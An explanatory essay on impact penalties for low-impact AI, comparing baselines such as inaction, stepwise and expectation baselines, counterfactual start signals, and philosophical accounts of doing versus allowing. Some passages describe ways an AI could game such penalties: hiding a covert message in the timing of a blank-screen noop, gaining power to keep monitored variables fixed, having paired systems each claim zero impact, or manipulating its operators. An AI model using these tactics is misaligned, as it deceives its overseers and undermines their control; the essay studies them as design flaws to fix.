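Replacing matter to create an alternative history can have unintended effects. If we insert a rain cloud into yesterday's clear sky, its sudden appearance frightens the picnickers, which isn't what the person asking meant to include. *Why are counterfactuals elusive?* grants that we can sometimes add the cloud when nobody is looking. More often, no physical change matches what the person had in mind.

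People who wonder about the picnic change "sunny" to "rainy" in their heads and rerun the rest. This simple intervention alarms nobody because their mental model leaves out where clouds come from. A designer's model can also avoid such alarm by leaving out the people who watch the robot, but then it leaves out any real effects on them too.

The same essay asks what would have happened if a Mr. Smith had won the last election. If we change only the final count, people may discover a counting error. If we change the ballots, voters will be surprised by their own votes. If we change the voters' minds, we have to decide what changed them. "The robot stood still" is similarly ambiguous. The command could vanish on its way to the arm, the program could fail to issue it, or the robot could have a different program. Engineers would find a fault in the first two cases, and in the third they would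 find a different robot with nothing wrong with it.

### What the operators do next

People's alarm matters more with an AI system than at a picnic, because they can restart the system. Suppose an AI system orders medicines for a hospital. One Monday it orders nothing and gives no reason. By noon the pharmacists are ordering by phone and engineers are reading the logs. The system is running again the next day.

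This makes a poor baseline for two reasons. First, a system that orders what the pharmacists would have ordered still has a measured impact, because it spared the hospital an investigation. Second, a harmful system may have little measured impact, because it does the same harm in the baseline a day later. Suppose the system will certainly cause a shortage of one drug by Friday, and that if operators find it idle, there is a 90% chance they restart it in time to cause the shortage. If nothing else could cause the shortage, its probability is 1 in the actual world and 0.9 in the baseline. The measured difference is 0.1, but it would be 1 if the system stayed off in the baseline.

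Arbital's *Low impact*, an encyclopedia entry on AI designs of this kind, describes a two-system version and credits Armstrong with noticing it. If each system takes over when the other fails, each can calculate that it changes almost nothing, even if together they change a lot. The entry also imagines an AI that edits its programmers so that they do whatever they would have done if it had taken the null action. If the null action is an unexplained silence, such an AI has a reason to make its operators look for a fault that doesn't exist.

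The operators resemble a juror in *Which counterfactuals should an AI follow?*. A journalist mentions in court that the accused took part in a brawl, and the judge tells the jury to reason as if that were false. A juror who assumes the accused wasn't in a brawl, but still remembers both remarks, has to explain why the journalist and the judge made them. The best explanation may be a conspiracy to frame the accused, which suggests innocence. The juror's mistake is to change an earlier event but keep the later evidence of it. A designer can avoid this mistake by recalculating everything after the branch point. But the operators in the comparison world will still have seen a working system stop for no reason, so they too will look for far-fetched explanations.

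The designer wants to remove the pharmacists' surprise from the baseline but keep the rest of their reaction. If nobody has ordered insulin, they will order it whatever the reason, and an accurate account of the system's effects should include that.

In conversation, people leave such conditions unsaid. Rennick and McDonnell (2025), in *Backwards counterfactuals*, imagine Fred, who was due to serve as a watchman on the Titanic but missed the boat. Fred says that if he had boarded, he would have had to abandon ship. He assumes the ship would still have sunk, although a watchman might have prevented it. Rennick and McDonnell call this "antecedent gluttony", because the "if" clause includes more than the speaker says. "If the system had done nothing" can likewise include "and nobody had found this strange". A listener can supply that condition, but for a program that calculates a penalty, the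 designer must write it down or arrange for it to be true.

### A start signal that can fail

Armstrong and Levinstein (2015), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, arrange for the alternative to be physically possible.

1. The designers make the AI's start depend on a signal that travels along a wire and through something noisy, such as an unstable gas.
2. The gas almost always lets the signal through, and the AI starts. This is event X. Very occasionally the gas blocks the signal and the AI stays off, which is event ¬X ("not X").
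3. The AI predicts the future given X and again given ¬X, using conditional probabilities.
4. The penalty R depends on how much the two predictions differ over a large set of coarse facts about the world. The AI maximises u − μR, where u is its score on the task and μ sets the weight of the penalty.

The score u has an upper limit, so no success at the task can outweigh an unlimited impact. The designers want to use the AI, so they can make the chance of a blocked signal tiny. This works because a prediction given ¬X doesn't depend on how likely ¬X was.

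The gas has an enormous number of exact states that look the same from outside. Under the laws of physics, most of them lead to X and a few lead to ¬X. Both outcomes fit the same large-scale past, as with human decisions in the Albert–Loewer theory, so the construction doesn't need a small miracle of the kind Lewis relied on.

The construction also avoids the difficulty that a digital robot posed for that theory, because a blocked start signal gives no evidence about the robot's program. In *The mathematics of reduced impact*, a post with an earlier version of the idea, one AI writes the code for a second AI and sends it along a wire where a random event occasionally erases it. Both predictions explicitly assume the same code and differ only in whether it arrived. The first AI still has to identify the right event in the world, though the post describes this as much simpler than the problems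 other approaches face.

This alternative branches off at deployment, so it is a version of the initial inaction baseline and can give an agent the same reason to put a rescued vase back. In *Un-manipulable counterfactuals*, Armstrong (2015) recommends any random event the AI can't influence, such as a chaotic process or a recorded result that nobody has revealed yet. Armstrong adds in the comments that the method isn't meant for counterfactuals about the agent's own decisions.

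A designer could still put the noise between the program and the arm, so that every command has a small chance of getting lost. No known work on impact measures proposes this, but it would give the stepwise baseline a physically lawful alternative to every action. In that alternative, the robot would see the vase and command a lift, but the arm would stay still. A lost command is also less alarming than a machine that never starts. For an inaction rollout, however, the connection would have to stay broken, because otherwise the robot would repeat the command.

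### When the failure is itself evidence

Armstrong and Levinstein use conditional probability for simplicity, but concede in a footnote that it may not be the right tool. The probabilities given ¬X are those someone should hold on learning that the signal failed, so they reflect everything the failure is evidence for. A designer who cares only about what starting the AI causes may prefer a causal supposition.

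The two approaches agree if what happens to the signal is independent of everything else that matters before the AI starts. Medical researchers rely on the same principle when they assign a drug at random. The gas is supposed to provide this independence, but a very rare failure undermines it.

Suppose the designers believe that the gas blocks one signal in a million, but they also allow a 1 in 1,000 chance that they built the device badly and that it blocks half of all signals. Now suppose the signal fails.

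- The probability of a bad device and a blocked signal was 0.001 × 0.5 = 0.0005.
- The probability of a good device and a blocked signal was 0.999 × 0.000001, or about 0.000001.

The designers should now be 99.8% sure that the device is bad. The comparison world is therefore one where the engineers made a mistake, and they may have made others. The AI didn't cause those mistakes, but the penalty would count their effects.

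The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano raised a general form of this objection in a comment on Armstrong's post. Conditioning on extremely improbable events can lead to strange beliefs, and the results depend heavily on how people behave in situations that almost never arise. Suppose a button sets off explosives 99.9999% of the time. If it fails, the people in charge will probably panic and turn the machine off anyway. Christiano prefers to condition on events that are reasonably likely.

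Armstrong and Levinstein accept the point about people, writing in another footnote that if the signal fails, humans are likely to question their probability estimates and try again. They cite two posts for possible remedies.

*Humans get different counterfactuals* proposes hiding the rare failure behind a more common one. The signal first passes through stage Y, which blocks it 1% of the time, and then through stage X, which blocks it with a very small probability ε. If the signal fails, people can't tell which stage blocked it, but the probability that it was Y is about 1 − 100ε, or 99.99% if ε is one in a million. People will therefore treat any failure as the common kind, which they can plan for, perhaps by committing in advance not to try again immediately. The AI conditions on X blocking the signal, but predicts that people will react as if Y had blocked it.

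This changes what people believe but not what the AI can infer, so the AI may still conclude that the rare stage was badly built. It seems simpler to remove the rare stage and condition on the 1% failure. The operators would behave the same way, and with the numbers above, the probability of a bad device after a failure would fall from 99.8% to about 5%. The main drawback would be that one start in a hundred fails.

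The other remedy comes from *Acausal trade barriers*, which proposes subtracting from an agent's score the score it would have expected if it had never started. In the post's example, an agent that values paperclips gets ten from a partner whether or not it starts, so those ten no longer count. Armstrong and Levinstein suggest adapting this method so that the AI ignores later attempts to restart it, but they don't work out the details. The subtraction alone wouldn't help, because it would also cancel any harm a restarted AI would have done.

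### Making the two worlds alike

Armstrong and Levinstein also suggest sealing the AI in a box so that nobody outside can see whether it is running. This is meant to keep the worlds with and without the AI as similar as possible, so that any visible difference comes from its decisions and not its presence. But the AI eventually has to send out a message, and a coherent message shows that it is on. People might discuss this and change economic policy or the direction of AI research. Every useful action would then have a large impact, so no value of μ would give a safe and useful AI.

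The designers therefore put a substitute in the box, such as a chatbot or a random selector, to produce a message when the AI is off. Suppose the task is to choose one of a thousand stocks. If the start signal fails, the selector picks a stock at random. The designers later announce whether the chosen stock outperformed all the others. The AI compares the world where it ran with the world where it stayed off, assuming that this announcement was favourable in both. A random choice leads to a favourable announcement one time in a thousand, so the world without the AI is lucky but not bizarre. The designers are equally fortunate in both worlds, so the AI isn't penalized for their good fortune, but its other effects still count.

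The same idea could help with the rescued vase. If the designer assumes that the vase survives in both worlds, the agent has no reason to put it back on the belt. This works only if the vase could realistically survive without the agent and the designer names its survival as the goal.

An AI that assumes something false can also run into evidence against it. In another of Armstrong and Levinstein's examples, two AIs each calculate one coordinate for aiming a laser at an asteroid, and each assumes that the other is off. This works if they are isolated computers, but if they are robots that can meet, each must invent complicated explanations for what it sees, and its behaviour is likely to become undefined. An AI that calculates a baseline from ¬X must leave out anything it could have observed only because it started.

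### Rewinding to a likely alternative

Fernandes proposes a general method for counterfactuals that follows Christiano's preference for likely events. Suppose we want to know what would have happened if A had been true.

1. Start at the time of A and go back until A and its absence were both reasonably probable, given the world's large-scale history up to that point. Ideally each had a probability of about 0.5.
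2. If A's probability was never close to 0.5, use the time when it was closest. If several times are equally close, use the latest. This is the branch point.
3. The probability that C would have followed is P(C | A, Prior), where Prior is the history up to the branch point.

For example, Clare met you at a café, and you wonder what would have happened if she hadn't come. The method goes back, perhaps several hours, to a time when she could easily have had a mishap, such as slipping in the bath. It doesn't go back far enough to make her a stranger, and it doesn't make her walk past the café door for no reason. If she hadn't come, she would probably have had a mishap, and you would probably have received a message explaining it.

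We can get a rainy picnic without making a cloud appear from nowhere if we go back to a time when rain was likely and let the cloud form in the usual way. But the picnickers may then see it coming and stay at home, so the alternative history may not contain a picnic.

Heitmann's branch-point time works similarly, but Fernandes requires the branch point to come no later than the antecedent. The physical justification is that what happens next is usually reasonably probable given the past, whereas what happened before is usually very improbable given the future. Fernandes also sees an advantage in having the system's dynamics, rather than the context of the conversation, determine the time of the branch point. If this worked for AI systems, the designer would have one less choice to make, because the time of the branch point would follow from the physics.

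### Deployment or each step?

Fernandes doesn't discuss impact measures, so the following application is an inference. Suppose managers are equally likely to deploy the robot or not. If they deploy it, there is a 60% chance that a worker puts a vase on the belt before noon. If the robot sees a vase, there is a 0.1% chance that it fails to lift it.

| Time | Chance that the robot stands still at noon | Likeliest reason if it does |
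|---|---|---|
| Before the managers decide | 0.70 | They didn't deploy it |
| After deployment, before the worker reaches the belt | 0.40 | There was no vase |
| With the vase on the belt | 0.001 | The robot had a fault |

The middle value is closest to 0.5, so the alternative branches off before the worker reaches the belt. From that point, almost every history in which the robot stands still contains no vase, so the baseline again implies that lifting the vase saved nothing.

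If the designer instead asks what would have happened if the managers had never deployed the robot, the branch point falls just before their decision. For a system with a fixed program, the method is better suited to questions about deployment than about individual steps, because the managers could have decided either way, while the program mostly fixed the robot's later actions. But the managers would have had a reason for deciding against deployment. If the most likely reason was a failed safety test, the baseline includes that test and everything it led to.

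The branch point moves again if we ask a more specific question. The chance that the robot stands still with a vase in front of it is 0.0003 before the managers decide, 0.0006 after deployment and 0.001 once the vase is on the belt. The method now selects the last of these moments, as the stepwise baseline does, but it compares the robot with a faulty one. If the robot chose its actions using physical noise, it could stand still in the stepwise branch without being faulty.

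The designer must therefore choose the wording before the dynamics can fix the branch point. Fernandes accepts that context helps determine which state of affairs a sentence describes.

### Control and evidence

Fernandes does not intend the method to show what an agent controls. Suppose you reliably swat flies and never decide to swat unless there is one. On the branch-point proposal, if you hadn't decided to swat, there would have been no fly. Learning that you didn't swat is therefore useful evidence that there was no fly, but you can't get rid of flies by deciding not to swat them.

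Fernandes argues that no single method can serve both purposes. A counterfactual used as evidence has to preserve the world's ordinary regularities, so it may need to change what led up to the event. In one used for control, the past must not depend on the decision, so the history has to branch at the decision, even if that requires something very improbable. Fernandes prefers to define control by whether an agent's decision makes an outcome more probable, given the evidence the agent has while deliberating. For the robot, that evidence includes the camera image, and given the image, standing still doesn't make it any more likely that the belt was empty.

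An impact penalty concerns what the agent causes, so a designer should use the control version. The branch-point method suits an investigator who finds an AI system idle and wants to know why.

Fernandes's distinction also explains why the operators' alarm is hard to remove. An ordinary reason for the robot to stand still is usually something about its surroundings, such as an empty belt, so the baseline changes facts it should hold fixed. If the robot stands still for no reason, the surroundings stay the same but people are surprised. A designer can largely avoid both problems by giving the system a cause of inaction that is familiar to its operators and unrelated to its task. A start signal that fails one time in a hundred would provide such a cause at deployment, and an occasional lost command would provide one at each step.

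## Deciding what counts as doing nothing

Suppose a robot's gripper is carrying a vase towards a shelf when the agent does nothing for one step. As with a lost command, the arm is left without instructions, and what it does next depends on how its engineers built it.

| State of the machine | What the motors receive | What happens to the vase |
|---|---|---|
| Off | No power | On some arms the brakes lock and the grip holds. On others the gripper opens and the vase falls. |
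| Idling | Power, and a command of zero | If the command sets a speed, the arm stops. If it sets a force, the arm sags under its own weight. |
| Holding its last command | The same number as before | If the number is a position, the arm stops when it gets there. If it is a speed, the arm swings on into the wall. |

Krakovna and colleagues choose the first row when they give the noop the same effect as switching the agent off for a step. The choice hardly matters in their gridworlds, because the simulated agent has no weight or momentum, but it matters a great deal in the block of flats from earlier. "If it did nothing, the setting would stay where it was" describes the third row, whereas with the heating off, the flats would have cooled towards the outside temperature.

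Physics has several concepts that come close to doing nothing, but they conflict. One is zero force, yet a car with no net force on it keeps its speed. Another is zero velocity, but a robot standing still on a moving train has a velocity relative to people on the platform. A third is using no energy, but a robot arm holding up a vase uses current if its motor bears the weight and none if a locked brake does. No physical law ranks any of these above the others. A running computer doesn't fully satisfy any of them, since even an idle processor draws current, warms the air and gives off faint radio waves.

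### Exploiting the null action

Suppose the designer defines the noop as "show nothing on the screen". If the penalty counts every small disturbance, any other action receives an enormous penalty, so the agent always takes the noop. But the agent can show nothing in many physically different ways. It can still vary its calculations, which changes its heat, its radio emissions and the exact moment at which the blank screen refreshes. The penalty doesn't count these differences, so the agent can use them for its other goals.

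This could be a useful channel. If the agent can choose among eight delays at each refresh, every refresh carries three bits. A thousand refreshes carry 3,000 bits, or about 375 characters of text, to anyone recording the timing.

The argument assumes a very fine-grained penalty. With a coarser one, the agent could take ordinary actions and would have less reason to hide its work inside the noop. The argument also assumes that the agent controls how it carries out the noop. A designer could define the noop from outside, as a switch that cuts the power, because a machine without power can't choose its timing. An idling machine would then differ slightly from its baseline because its processor is warm. But a measure that doesn't detect that warmth probably won't detect the timing of a blank screen either, and will register only what people do after reading the message.

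### Spilled coffee

Krakovna and colleagues point out that on a winding road, where doing nothing means a crash, an agent with the stepwise baseline gets no penalty for spilling coffee in the car, since the crash would have spilled it anyway. The result is worse with some deviation measures, such as one that counts one unit if the state of the car (whole or wrecked) differs from the baseline and one unit if the state of the coffee (in the cup or spilled) does.

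| At the bend, the agent | Car | Coffee | Losses compared with the noop | All differences from the noop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steers smoothly | Whole | In the cup | 0 | 2 |
| Jerks the wheel round | Whole | Spilled | 0 | 1 |
| Does nothing | Wrecked | Spilled | 0 | 0 |

A measure that counts only losses gives all three the same score. One that counts every difference gives smooth driving the highest penalty, so only the task reward keeps the car on the road.

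Branching at deployment avoids this if the car was parked at the time. Lindner and colleagues note that if the AI took over from a human driver at speed, the initial inaction baseline also begins with a crash. They also find that the noop causes problems in inaction rollouts, which assume that the agent stops acting after its current action. In such a rollout, an agent that jumps does nothing to prepare for its landing, so the penalty for jumping includes a fall that the agent would have avoided. They recommend trying other rollout policies, such as the agent's actual policy.

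### What other drivers were going to do

We can test possible replacements for the noop with the example of motorway traffic. How much the other drivers affect you depends on what you imagine them doing instead.

| Imagined alternative | The road in that world | Measured effect on you |
|---|---|---|
| They fall asleep at the wheel | Crashes and an enormous traffic jam | Every driver who stays awake affects you hugely |
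| They never left home | Empty | Every driver affects you by keeping you from doing 120 mph |
| They drive as you expected | Ordinary traffic | Ordinary drivers have almost no effect, and one who falls asleep and causes a crash has a large one |

The expectation baseline gives the answer most people would. In simpler cases it gives the same result as the inaction baseline. You don't expect a particular stranger to step on your foot or take your wallet, so if one does, both baselines count the full impact.

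Defenders of the inaction baseline can reply that the expectation baseline is a counterfactual too, because someone has to work out how the world would have gone if everything had happened as expected. That takes a lot of information from people, and their answers may be inconsistent. For example, someone who is surprised by a friend's behaviour may also feel that they should have expected it. Supporters of the expectation baseline accept that nobody knows how to write it as code, and they offer it mainly as an account of what people mean by impact. Inaction is hard to define for human drivers, though, because a driver's life, unlike a training episode, has no obvious starting point for "never left home".

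A penalty based on what people expect would also weaken as they got used to the damage. If a delivery robot scratches a door every week, the residents come to expect scratches and the penalty disappears. An agent could remove the penalty faster by announcing the damage in advance. The designer could instead use expectations recorded before deployment, but these would soon be out of date.

### Using a policy as the default

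A designer can also specify a baseline policy directly instead of asking people what they expect. Krakovna and colleagues suggest "following the road" for the car, but add that such a policy is hard to define without reference to the task. Lindner and colleagues propose a policy that experts know to be safe. For a car, this might be to slow down and stop on the hard shoulder. The coffee would stay in the cup if the car did this, so spilling it counts as an impact. But writing the policy takes time and isn't always feasible, and in 2021 Lindner and colleagues regarded safe baselines for continuous control as an open problem.

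An earlier, less trained version of the same system would be an easier baseline to obtain, since it already exists and can stay on the road. No known work tests this option. Its likely weakness is that the baseline would include the earlier version's faults. If that version spilled coffee at every bend, the system would again receive no penalty for spilling it.

Medicine has to make the same choice. *Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) measures harm by how much better off a person would have been under a default action. Its example is a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% and has no effect on the rest. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20%. Both leave 80% of patients alive, but only treatment 2 kills people who would have recovered without treatment. The last column below extends the paper's numbers to a different default, assuming that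 each treatment's effect on a patient is independent of how that patient would have fared otherwise.

| What the doctor does | Expected harm if the default is no treatment | Expected harm if the default is treatment 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30 |
| Gives treatment 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Gives treatment 2 | 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10 | 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 |

With treatment 1 as the default, doing nothing becomes the most harmful choice. Richens and colleagues would choose the default to suit the question. They would use a placebo to measure the harm a medicine does, and standard clinical practice to measure the harm a negligent doctor does. *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (2022) uses default utilities instead of default actions, so its baseline is how well off someone would normally be. For the car, the designer would have to specify that coffee normally stays in its cup. The designer would no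 longer need a noop, but would have to supply a normal level for everything that matters, which is close to the list of side effects that impact penalties were supposed to replace.

### When a second system is waiting

Even a safe noop gives the wrong answer for the pair of AI systems mentioned earlier, each of which takes over when the other fails. Suppose they irrigate farmland from the same lake, and each lowers the water by 50 cm over a summer.

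| Which systems do nothing | Fall in the water level |
|---|---|
| Neither | 100 cm |
| The first only | 100 cm |
| The second only | 100 cm |
| Both | 0 cm |

Each system measures its own impact as zero, although together they have lowered the lake by a metre. The result is the same when an AI has built the second system itself.

Philosophers call this problem preemption, in which one cause produces an effect that another was ready to produce. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* gives the example of Franz, an SS officer who tortures a prisoner to death. If Franz had stayed at home with a sore throat, his colleague Hans would have done the same thing at the same time. Judged only by what would have happened without him, Franz merely allowed the death, though he plainly killed the man. In *Most Ways I could Move*, Woollard concludes from such cases that an outcome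 can result from someone's action without depending on it in the simple counterfactual sense.

One response is to trace the path from the action to the outcome and block the others. Richens and colleagues provide a path-dependent measure of harm for complicated cases. For the lake, this could mean stopping the first system while holding the second to its usual share. The level then falls by 50 cm instead of 100, so each system has an impact of 50 cm and the two impacts add up to the full 100 cm.

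But the method doesn't identify which responses to block. The baseline for the hospital's ordering system should include the pharmacists' phone orders. If we blocked those too, the AI would get credit for every dose given in the hospital. A designer could treat all the systems under one operator as a single agent and switch them off together, while leaving people free to react. That would resolve the lake example if one company ran both systems. But if two rivals ran them, each could still truthfully say that the other would have taken the water.

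### Counting the ways an agent could move

Someone chose each of these defaults. In *Negation and Abstention*, Jonathan Bennett tried to distinguish making something happen from allowing it, without choosing a default. He compares two people near a cliff. One pushes a parked vehicle, which rolls over the edge. The other sees a vehicle already rolling and doesn't put a rock in its way. Bennett represents all the exact ways a person could move at that moment as points in a square, and draws a line between those that lead to the crash and those that don't. In the first case, only a tiny part of the square leads to the crash, so the person made it happen. In the second, nearly all of it does, so the person allowed it. If the line divides the square more evenly, there is no answer to whether the person made the crash happen or allowed it.

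Bennett wrote about people, so applying the test to a machine is an inference. Suppose the robot beside the belt has ten commands. "Lift" saves the vase, and the other nine, including "wait", let it break. The robot waits. Under the test, it allowed the vase to break, because nine of its ten commands lead to that result. Now an engineer replaces "lift" with a separate command for each possible grip.

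| Commands that save the vase | Commands that don't | Share that lead to a broken vase | Result if the robot waits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 90% | It allowed the breakage |
| 10 | 9 | 47% | No answer |
| 100 | 9 | 8% | It made the vase break |

Nothing in the room has changed except the length of a menu.

Bennett anticipated the difficulty and measured the square by how specific a description is about space and time. Each way of moving the rock into place has an "echo", a similar movement that narrowly misses. Dividing the successful movements more finely also divides their echoes, and many other movements remain. Woollard shows that this doesn't work as it stands. "He moves his head up" and "he moves his head down" seem equally specific, but a full description of the body might include many more ways of doing one than the other. There are also infinitely many movements, and the members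 of two infinite sets can be paired exactly even when the sets differ in size in the relevant sense. For example, every number on an endless line can be paired with a number between 0 and 1, even though the line is longer.

Woollard's replacement has three steps:

1. Record how far each muscle has lengthened or shortened at every moment. A movement f is then a list of curves f₁, f₂ and so on, one for each muscle.
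2. Define the distance between two movements as d(f, g) = √(Σₙ ∫ (fₙ − gₙ)² dt), which is small when every muscle does nearly the same thing throughout.
3. Cover each set of movements with "balls" of radius r, where a ball contains everything within distance r of its centre. The larger set is the one that needs more balls whenever r is small enough.

With this measure, the movements that put the rock in place are a small part of the total. A robot's motors could take the place of muscles in this measure. But an engineer can describe a motor by its position, speed or force, and regions of equal size in one description may differ in size in another.

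Which option counts as negative can depend on how the space of options is measured. Pruss (2020), in *Bennett's positive and negative instrumentality*, represents a person's possible velocities on flat ground as a disc whose radius is their top speed. Speeds below half the maximum fill a quarter of the disc, so moving faster than that fills three quarters and counts as the negative option, which seems wrong. By the same reasoning, the faster speeds would fill half the space for a robot on a rail and seven eighths for a drone. If we list speed and direction separately and give equal space to equal ranges of speed, the share on flat ground also becomes a half. Bennett could reply that three quarters isn't lopsided enough to count, and he accepts that "he moves" is a negative description, but neither point helps a designer choose between the ways of measuring.

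A small set of possible actions causes problems under any measure. Woollard mentions an almost paralysed man who can only leave his finger where it is, press down, or press down further, and either press calls a nurse. Two of his three movements have that result, so Bennett's test seems to class calling the nurse as an omission. Woollard thinks a better account of which movements are "possible" would solve this. A software agent whose only commands are "wait", "send" and "send as urgent" is in much the same position, and its possible actions are exactly those its programmer wrote.

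### When keeping still does the damage

The best-known counterexamples to Bennett concern a man called Henry. In one, metal dust hangs in the air of a sealed room. If Henry keeps perfectly still, the dust settles, closes a circuit and sets off an explosion that kills Bill. In the other, any movement by Henry triggers a motion detector that sets off the explosion. A robot in Henry's place might have 100 commands, one of which is "wait".

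| | Commands that kill Bill | Bennett's test | Penalty relative to waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dust: the robot waits | 1 of 100 | It made the death happen | None |
| Motion detector: the robot moves | 99 of 100 | It allowed the death | Full |

Most people's judgments fit the noop baseline in both cases. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that it seems permissible for Henry to stay still in the first room, but not to move in the second, if that is the only way to save five other people.

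Bennett thinks people are misled because in ordinary life keeping still rarely makes a difference. He asks us to imagine Henry sweating and straining to keep still because he wants the explosion. Henry's stillness then feels much more like making the explosion happen. Another of Bennett's examples poses a harder problem for a noop baseline. An agent finds himself sitting on someone's chest, and she will suffocate unless he moves. A robot that has parked on a patient's oxygen tube is in the same position. If it keeps still, it matches its stepwise baseline and incurs no further penalty.

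The philosopher Alan Donagan proposed a test that is closer to the noop. He asked whether the outcome would have happened if the person had not exercised their agency at all. The person might still move, since a muscle spasm would move them unless they stopped it. They would also still be present, which matters because someone may have set the vehicle rolling only when they saw the person standing there. To apply the test to a machine, we have to decide which parts count as its agency. If a walking robot has one program for planning and another for balance, switching off the planner leaves it standing, while switching off both makes it fall over.

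Bennett suspects that people use both tests and feel confident only when the two agree. But a designer can't rely on agreement alone. Suppose an AI is driving a car around a sharp bend, where only 5 of 100 steering positions keep the car on the road. The car crashes if the AI does nothing, and it crashes in most of the other positions too. Both tests therefore imply that an AI that leaves the road merely allowed the crash, even if it swerved. Describing the outcome more narrowly, as hitting one particular tree, would reverse the answer.

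Counting movements doesn't solve the backup problem either. In one example, an assassin, Sassan, shoots his victim while a second assassin, Baxter, stands ready to shoot if Sassan hesitates. Almost anything Sassan could have done would have ended in the victim's death, so by Bennett's test Sassan only allowed the death. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Bennett answered that Sassan may still have made the victim die at that exact moment. The philosopher Frances Howard-Snyder then changed the example so that Baxter's bullet would have arrived at the same moment.

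Bennett doubted that his distinction matters morally. He argued that when someone's movement causes harm, the fact that many other movements would have caused the same harm can't make it better or worse. Woollard thinks the difference between acts and omissions does matter, though showing why takes a lot of further argument. The number of movements that would cause the same harm seems irrelevant for the car. Its owner has an AI drive because most steering positions lead off the road, so the sensible default comes from the task of driving, and it is to stay in lane or stop somewhere safe.

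## Deciding how finely to describe the world and which chance events to keep

A car that stays in its lane pushes the air aside differently from one that stops on the hard shoulder. Like the lifted finger in an earlier example, this can be enough to change the weather later. So a designer who has settled on a safe default still has to decide which differences from it count. Armstrong and Levinstein call this the fundamental challenge for low-impact AI. Physically, everything an AI does or fails to do affects all possible futures, and the effects compound. It doesn't matter to people if a president's atoms end up slightly further to the left, but an exact comparison of particles would count that difference too.

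### When every action changes everything

Suppose a delivery robot can stay in its dock, earn 10 points by carrying a parcel around a vase, or earn 12 by taking a shortcut that breaks the vase. The deviation is 0 if every particle is where it would have been had the robot stayed in its dock, and 1 otherwise. Both deliveries move particles, so both have a deviation of 1.

| What the robot does | Task reward | Deviation | Total if β = 5 | Total if β = 20 |
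|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stays in its dock | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Delivers carefully | 10 | 1 | 5 | −10 |
| Takes the shortcut | 12 | 1 | 7 | −8 |

The robot breaks the vase if β is below 12 and never leaves its dock if β is above 12. No value of β makes the careful delivery the best choice, because both deliveries lose the same amount.

A measure with no upper limit has much the same problem in a chaotic environment, where tiny differences soon grow into large ones whatever the agent did. Lindner and colleagues describe the same two outcomes. A heavy penalty makes the agent do nothing, and a light one can't separate real damage from chaotic change. They add that a heavy penalty hardly interferes with normal work if only unusual actions, such as firing a weapon, set off the chaos, but it stops the agent from working at all if moving around is enough.

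The light penalty can allow much worse things than a broken vase. An agent that has already displaced every air molecule over an ocean incurs no extra penalty for arranging them into a hurricane, so the penalty would not deter it from causing one if that helped with its task.

Tests might not reveal this problem. An agent that models the world as rooms and parcels will predict that most of its actions leave most things unchanged, so the penalty will differ between actions. If the agent later learns enough physics to trace its effects on every molecule, every action will receive the maximum penalty, and the penalty will no longer guide its choices. Limiting the agent's ability to predict would prevent this, but Lindner and colleagues advise against it because an agent needs foresight to avoid causing damage.

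### Comparing probabilities over coarse variables

Armstrong and Levinstein imagine an AI that makes breakfast for a capricious voter on the day of a very close election. Partly because the AI serves apricots instead of biscuits, the voter chooses Alice over Bob, and Alice wins. If we compare this history with the one where the AI serves biscuits, the breakfast had an enormous effect. But many other small things could have swung the election, and nobody could have predicted which way the apricots would push it. Armstrong and Levinstein conclude that the breakfast shouldn't count as high impact, and that a penalty should compare what someone could have predicted beforehand.

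Their method has three steps:

1. Choose millions or even billions of varied facts about the world, such as the average brightness of the night at the South Pole and the speed at which Jupiter's moon Io rotates. Divide any continuous quantity into ranges.
2. For each possible world w, list the values of all these variables. Call the list V_w. Worlds with the same list belong to the same cell and count as equivalent.
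3. Predict the probability of each cell if the AI starts (X) and if it stays off (¬X). The penalty is the largest difference:

R = max_w |P(V_w | X) − P(V_w | ¬X)|

Without the cells, the comparison would be useless, because an exact world either contains the running AI or doesn't, so one of its two probabilities is always zero. For the same reason, the list can't include anything too closely tied to the AI, such as its electricity consumption. The whole country's consumption would be acceptable if the AI's share is too small to distinguish from normal variation. Nobody has to measure the variables, since the AI only estimates their probabilities. Rough definitions are good enough, so a stock exchange's closing price could be defined as whatever signal comes down a particular wire.

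Armstrong and Levinstein give this formula as one option and mention that softer versions might work. A designer would need a softer version, as a simple example shows. Suppose the list has 20 independent variables, each like the toss of a fair coin, which makes about a million equally likely cells. The AI then forces one variable to come up heads every time. Half the cells become impossible and the rest become twice as likely, but no cell's probability changes by more than about one in a million. R is therefore close to zero, although the AI completely controls that variable.

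Total variation distance deals with this by adding up the absolute differences across all the cells and halving the total. It runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that never overlap. However, it gives too high a value when the AI makes tiny changes to many variables.

| What the AI does | R | Total variation distance | Largest change in any one variable |
|---|---|---|---|
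| Forces 1 of 20 coins to land heads | 0.000001 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Moves each of 10,000 coins from 50% heads to 52% | Almost 0 | 0.95 | 0.02 |

With billions of variables, total variation would again keep the penalty near its maximum. The measure in the last column gives sensible results in both rows, but it misses changes in how variables depend on each other. For example, an AI could make two hospitals lose power at the same time instead of independently, without changing either hospital's chance of a power cut.

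Armstrong and Levinstein also describe a measure that needs no list. It rests on the idea that if someone lived in nineteenth-century London and no trace of them remains, they probably had very little impact. We imagine giving an ideal reasoner a random share of all the data about the world 50 years from now. The measure is how large that share must be before the data are ten times likelier with the AI than without it, or the reverse. If a tiny share is enough, the AI has left traces everywhere. The AI would have to estimate what this reasoner would conclude, which is much harder than forecasting the brightness of the South Pole.

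### Power and ignorance

Armstrong and Levinstein concede in a footnote that an agent with enough power could keep every variable on the list at its expected value while changing everything else. They intend to use the list to catch an AI while it is still gaining that power, and they expect each added variable to make a loophole harder to find.

But a long list also gives the agent an incentive to gain that power. Almost any useful task will shift some of the variables a little, and an agent could reduce its penalty by building machinery to push them back. Comparing probabilities weakens this incentive. If the agent can't foresee how it will change next month's weather, its forecasts with and without its actions are the same, so it has nothing to correct. But it still has an incentive to cancel any effect it can foresee.

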